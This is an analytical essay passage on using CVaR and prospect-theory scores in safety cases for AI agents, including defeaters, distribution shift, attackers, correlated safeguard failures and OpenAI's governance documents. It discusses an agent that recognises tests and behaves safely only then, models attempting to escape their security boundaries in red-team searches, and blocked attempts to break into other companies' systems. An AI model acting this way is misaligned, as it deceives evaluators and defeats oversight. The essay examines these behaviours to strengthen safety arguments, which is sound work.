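An auditor can also score a forecast against several episodes at once. *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) shows that this works when the weighting function is a polynomial. For example, with w(p) = 2p − p² and linear value, the loss-only score is the average of the larger cost in two independent episodes. The auditor can draw episodes in pairs and score the forecast by its squared error against the larger cost in each pair. The cubic weighting function that Rieger and Wang proposed would need three episodes at a time.

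Neither solution applies exactly to the 1992 curve, because it is neither a polynomial nor a series of straight segments. An auditor who wants to rank forecasts of a score that uses this curve could instead ask each forecaster for the full distribution of costs. Scoring functions for whole distributions are well established, and the auditor can then calculate CVaR or a CPT score from the best-scoring forecast.

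## Using either number in a safety argument

Neither a CVaR limit nor a CPT score shows that an agent is safe until someone connects it to a decision. Aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries usually make that connection with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It has a claim, evidence for the claim, and premises that connect the evidence to the claim. A fact that would make a premise false is called a defeater, and a good reviewer spends most of the time looking for one.

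### An argument from a CVaR limit

Suppose a developer has tested an agent on 100,000 episodes, and the costs, in dollars, match the running example exactly. The argument could then go as follows.

1. The recorded cost of an episode covers all the harm that matters.
2. In 100,000 independent test episodes, 1% cost 300, 9% cost 20 and the rest cost nothing.
3. No episode can cost more than 300.
4. With 95% confidence, the CVaR at α = 0.05 under test conditions is therefore at most 98.
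5. Episodes in use have the same distribution of costs as the test episodes.
6. The CVaR in use is therefore at most 98, which is within the limit of 100.
7. The authority responsible for this service accepts a CVaR of 100.
8. The agent is therefore acceptably safe for this service.

Steps 4, 6 and 8 follow from the others, so a critic has to attack one of the other five.

The cost scale in step 1 may leave out some harms. Majumdar and Pavone require costs in money because money has a tangible value, but a dollar figure can omit people who never claim compensation and harm that a safeguard happened to prevent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants developers to record an incident as soon as an AI system intends or attempts harm, even if something stops it. If the test log contains 50 blocked attempts to break into another company's computers, each has a cost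 of zero and the CVaR does not change. A developer could assign blocked attempts a nonzero cost or report them separately.

The test sample in step 2 is misleading if the agent can recognise a test. Suppose the agent causes a disaster in 1% of ordinary episodes, but recognises nine tenths of tests and avoids disasters in those. The measured disaster rate would then be 0.1%, and the CVaR would be about 26 instead of 76. Running more tests would not help, because the agent would recognise nine tenths of those too. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress.

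### Shifts, attackers and common causes

Step 5, on the deployment distribution, is probably the weakest premise for most agents. A CVaR limit keeps the mean cost within d if no episode becomes more than 1/α times as likely, but step 6 is about the CVaR in use, which requires a stricter test. If no episode becomes more than k times as likely, the CVaR in use at α is at most the tested CVaR at α/k, because selecting the worst 5% of episodes in use multiplies their probabilities by 20, and the shift multiplies them by at most k. To allow for failures becoming twice as common, the developer would need to test at α = 0.025. The running example has a CVaR of 132 at that level, which exceeds the limit of 100.

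A safety case also applies to a particular context, and a guarantee on VaR may hold only on average across contexts. Simeone shows how to certify a VaR by building a set of possible states that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, then choosing the action whose worst result over that set is best. When nothing is known about the environment beyond the data, conformal prediction, a standard method, can guarantee this probability only on average over situations. For example, a driving agent's set could contain the true state every time by day but only half the time at night. If a tenth of its trips are at night, the average is still 95%, but a safety case for night driving could not rely on that figure.

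Simeone describes three ways to handle an unknown environment. The developer can check that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, guard against a set of plausible distributions, or assume a form for the environment and use Bayesian inference to express uncertainty about its parameters. Each replaces step 5 with a weaker premise that is easier to defend. But the frequency check is easy to pass, since even a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the overall average passes it.

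An attacker who chooses the inputs does more damage than a change in the weather. If attackers control 2% of the episodes in the running example and always cause a disaster, the CVaR rises from 76 to about 187. At just over 4%, it reaches 300, the maximum cost. Random testing provides no evidence about how often attackers will appear or succeed, so the developer has to search for successful attacks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a search, in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to escape their own security boundaries. A failed search is weaker evidence than a random sample, because it has no confidence level and the next attacker may be better.

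When attackers can trigger failures at will, the argument depends almost entirely on the maximum loss. For a payment agent, a spending cap may be enough to establish that maximum. For an agent that can use a computer, it depends on containment. OpenAI concludes from the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. OpenAI uses four layers of protection, so that others can prevent or limit harm if one fails. Mowshowitz thinks some expected interference with outsiders is acceptable if the damage stays well within what OpenAI can pay and OpenAI does pay, but he sees unbounded damage as very different.

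Layers help less when one cause can defeat several of them. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in 1% of episodes, and an action that gets past all four layers causes a loss of one million. If each layer misses one attempt in ten, independently of the others, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20. If all four miss the same tenth of attempts, it is 20,000. A developer who measures each layer's miss rate separately cannot tell these two cases apart.

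The same is true of many copies of one agent. The sum of the single-episode limits is still a valid limit on the day's total, even if every copy fails at once. But if the copies share a fault, any argument that treats them as independent is invalid, including step 2, which assumes independent test episodes.

### The matching argument from a CPT score

Suppose the service currently costs its customers a sure 15 per episode, and the developer wants to argue that the agent is safe enough because customers would prefer it. The cost scale, test sample, maximum cost and deployment distribution are the same as before. With the 1992 parameters and the same upper bounds on the probabilities, the agent's certainty equivalent is at most about 12.4, compared with 10.4 when the probabilities are known. The rest of the argument could go as follows.

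1. The customers measure losses from a cost of zero, and the 1992 parameters describe how they feel about them.
2. Someone with these parameters would therefore rather bear the agent's costs than a sure cost of 15.
3. Whatever such a person would accept is safe enough.
4. The agent is therefore acceptably safe for this service.

The first premise is empirical, and a survey of customers could refute it. For example, a customer with g = 0.55 has a certainty equivalent of 17.3 even when the probabilities are known, and would refuse the agent.

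The premise in step 3 is harder to support. The CVaR argument also relies on someone's acceptance, but there an authority considers a stated amount of harm and decides whether to allow it, whereas step 3 replaces that decision with a model of a person's choices. Under the 1992 model, a person prefers a 90% chance of losing 100 to a sure loss of 80. An authority that adopted step 3 would have to approve that preference as well as predict it.

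A developer could avoid step 3 by using the bound for loss-only scores, under which a certainty equivalent of at most 12.4 implies a CVaR of at most about 150. But this would be a CVaR argument with a looser limit, and the authority would still have to decide whether 150 is acceptable.

### The case for modelling acceptance

The best reason to use a CPT score is that many systems serve people, who care about more than the worst 5% of outcomes. Prashanth and colleagues argue that a designer who wants to serve human needs must first understand how humans behave. They also reject expected utility as a model of preferences, because experiments contradict it whatever the shape of the utility curve.

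Their traffic example shows that minimising CVaR can conflict with what travellers prefer. Suppose a city can give every traveller either a certain delay of 50 minutes or a 1% chance of a 300-minute delay and otherwise none. At α = 0.05, the CVaRs are 50 and 60 minutes, so a planner who minimises CVaR would delay everyone by 50 minutes. With the 1992 prospect-theory parameters, travellers would accept a certain delay of at most about 7.7 minutes to avoid the gamble. That is more than the gamble's average delay of 3 minutes, so they do give the rare long delay extra weight, but not enough to accept 50 minutes on every trip. It is hard to see why a planner should overrule them when they bear the delays themselves.

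Prashanth and colleagues also argue that overweighting small probabilities can make up for errors in the probability model. In their example, stock A gains $10,000 with probability 0.001, and stock B always gains $11. An investor who compares average gains prefers B but would switch to A if the probability were 0.002, so a small error in the model reverses the decision.

Under the 1992 parameters, the investor prefers A at either probability, because A is worth a sure gain of about $81 at 0.001 and $129 at 0.002. But if B paid $100 instead of $11, the same small error would again reverse the decision, so the decision is still sensitive to that error, only at a different payoff for B. Overweighting also makes the investor less careful about rare gains. With B paying $11, the investor would choose A until the probability of A's gain fell to about 1 in 18,000, where A's average gain is about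 54 cents.

The argument is much stronger for losses. The 1992 curve multiplies a 1% probability by about 4, a 1-in-10,000 probability by about 17, and a one-in-a-million probability by about 72. The allowance for error therefore grows as the event becomes rarer and its true frequency becomes harder to establish. CVaR at α = 0.05 never multiplies a probability by more than 20.

Majumdar and Pavone note that any coherent measure equals the highest mean cost over some set of probability models, and they connect prospect theory with people's dislike of not knowing the odds. In the running example, losses are rare enough for the 1992 curve to behave like a concave one, so the loss-only score is the highest mean felt loss over a set of models. The worst of these models gives the disaster a probability of about 4% and the mishap about 13%, so the score offers real protection against an optimistic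 model.

However, the curved value function removes some of it. Under that worst model, the mean cost is 14.5, while the certainty equivalent is 10.4. A developer who budgets 10.4 per episode would run short if the error that the weights account for occurred. A linear value function would avoid this but describe people less well.

### Perceived safety in a controller

In *Risk-perception-aware control design under dynamic spatial risks*, Suresh and Martínez (2021) build a person's perception of risk into a robot's safety constraint. They worry that a controller based on expected cost or CVaR may not match how people perceive risk, making them distrust it or feel uncomfortable around it. This is a legitimate safety concern because users may switch off or override a robot that frightens them.

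In this design, each position has an uncertain cost that rises as the robot gets closer to a moving obstacle. A risk model, such as CPT or CVaR, converts this cost into a perceived risk, and a position counts as safe if the perceived risk is at most a tolerance ρ. At each moment the controller makes the smallest change to the robot's planned motion that keeps it in the safe region. In a simulation with one obstacle, the planned path led to a collision, but the controller steered the robot around the obstacle and still got it to the goal. Raising the CPT parameters for loss aversion or sensitivity to large costs made the robot swerve more widely. Changing the tail fraction of a CVaR controller made much less difference.

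Suresh and Martínez count this range as an advantage. They call a model "most versatile" if even the costliest positions count as safe under some parameters and only the least costly do under others. They prove that CPT has this property and CVaR does not. In one illustration, costs run from 1 to 200 and the tolerance is 27, yet with suitable parameters the person perceives the entire space as safe.

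In a safety argument, this lets the developer make any position pass by choosing whose parameters to use, though it may be right as a description of how people differ. With λ = 1 and no probability weighting, a guaranteed cost of 200 passes if the exponent is below about 0.62, because 200^0.62 is just under 27. Camerer and Ho's estimate of 0.37 is well below that, and gives a felt cost of only about 7, or 16 with λ = 2.25. If the position where the robot hits the obstacle has a cost of 200, the constraint no longer rules out a collision.

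Part of the problem is a mismatch of units. Suresh and Martínez compare a felt cost, which is in units of cost raised to a power, with a tolerance in ordinary cost. Dividing every cost and the tolerance by 100 would make the maximum cost 2 and the tolerance 0.27. The felt cost of 2 would then be above 1 for any exponent between 0 and 1, so the same position would fail. Comparing the certainty equivalent with the tolerance would fix this, because a certain cost of 200 has a certainty equivalent of 200 for everyone. Attitudes to risk would then affect only how people assess uncertain costs, as they should.

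Even with this repair, perceived risk and actual risk can differ. If a person underestimates a hazard, a controller designed to satisfy that person's perception of risk would be dangerous. Suresh and Martínez left tests with real users outside the scope of their paper.

A defender of CPT can reply that a system can be safe and still carry some risk. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car whose only goal was never to crash would stay in the garage. The definition by Feakins and colleagues requires a system to be *acceptably* safe, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system poses no unacceptable risk. If a safety argument has to conclude that a risk is acceptable, evidence about what people accept is relevant, and CVaR provides none.

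The reply succeeds for a limited claim. A CPT score can be evidence that informed people would agree to a risk they bear themselves, if someone has measured their attitudes. It can't show that outsiders would agree. Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan's view that people expect an AI company not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses at all, and to train its models only if it can guarantee this. A certainty equivalent can't express that position, because Heelan is describing a condition the company must meet, not an amount people would accept in exchange for the risk. A prediction that people would accept a risk also doesn't show that they should, especially if they would change their minds after seeing the worst cases.

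### Optimising one score under a limit on the other

A developer can keep the two claims separate by training an agent to maximise a CPT score subject to a CVaR limit. The table compares three agents, using the 1992 parameters and a reference point of zero. The first never causes a loss. The other two have the same probabilities of a mishap and a disaster as the running example, and each causes a loss of 20 in a mishap.

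| Agent | Gain when nothing goes wrong | Disaster | Mean gain | CVaR of cost at 0.05 | CPT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | None | 8 | −8 | 6.2 |
| Moderate | 60 | 300 | 49.2 | 76 | 8.5 |
| Bold | 100 | 600 | 82.2 | 136 | 12.0 |

Minimising CVaR selects the cautious agent, and maximising the score alone selects the bold one. With a CVaR limit of 100, the combined design selects the moderate agent.

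The CVaR limit supports the claim that the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes is at most 100. The prospect-theory score supports the claim that, among the agents within the limit, a person with these parameters would like this one best. If the developer has misjudged the person, the second claim fails but the first still holds. If the CVaR estimate is wrong, a high score does not support the first claim, because large gains may have produced that score.

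The two parts can also measure different people's outcomes. For a delivery robot, the score could cover what customers gain and lose, while the limit covers only injuries to pedestrians, so no benefit to customers could offset an injury. This version of the design seems the most attractive because customers can consent to risks to themselves but not to risks to pedestrians.

Training an agent against a CVaR limit usually produces a CVaR estimate that is too low, because the optimiser compares many agents and tends to select those whose CVaR it has underestimated. So the auditor should test the finished agent on new episodes. The closest experiment so far is probably that of Markowitz and colleagues, who trained agents on reweighted rewards under a limit on average cost. A natural next step would be to replace the average with CVaR.

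Majumdar and Pavone suggest the simpler alternative of learning how people evaluate risk in a particular application and having the robot use that measure. They consider only measures that satisfy their axioms. The learned measure would reflect human attitudes to the tail without the reversals that a reference point causes, but it would fit people's choices less closely where those choices break the axioms.

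### What developers' documents specify

OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in September 2026. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover this stage of training, not deployment.

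Much of the procedure consists of looking for defeaters. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, describes a "dissent report" in which another team member looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Any new problem that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause all the affected runs.

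Neither news account includes a tail fraction or a limit on average harm. Mowshowitz's list of headings includes worst-case stress tests and residual risk, but no tail quantity. He doubts that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, and that at each stage it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. It attaches no numerical limit to this judgement.

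OpenAI's other criteria concern the kind of risk, the capability of a model or the size of a harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks as California's frontier AI law defines them and systemic risks as the EU AI Act does. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes OpenAI's proposal that companies prove their safeguards adequate before a model passes a set level of capability. OpenAI would measure that level mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Perplexity may be a useful trigger for a safety case, but it does not measure harm, so a limit on it could not serve as the cost limit in the argument above. InfoCom also reports OpenAI's view that society must decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which would require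 acceptance through a political process rather than by a modelled individual.

OpenAI comes closest to a cost threshold in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which defines severe harm as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition gives a size but no frequency. It may also change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its safety rules.

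Converting this threshold to a CVaR limit shows why a developer might argue from safeguards instead. If severe harm means a loss of $200 billion and an agent runs 10,000 episodes a day, a CVaR limit of $1 million per episode at α = 0.05 could still allow such a loss about once every 400 days. Allowing it only once in 1,000 years would require a limit of about $1,100. To support that lower limit with 95% confidence by random testing alone, assuming no loss can exceed $200 billion, the developer would need about 11 billion harmless episodes, or 3,000 years of operation.
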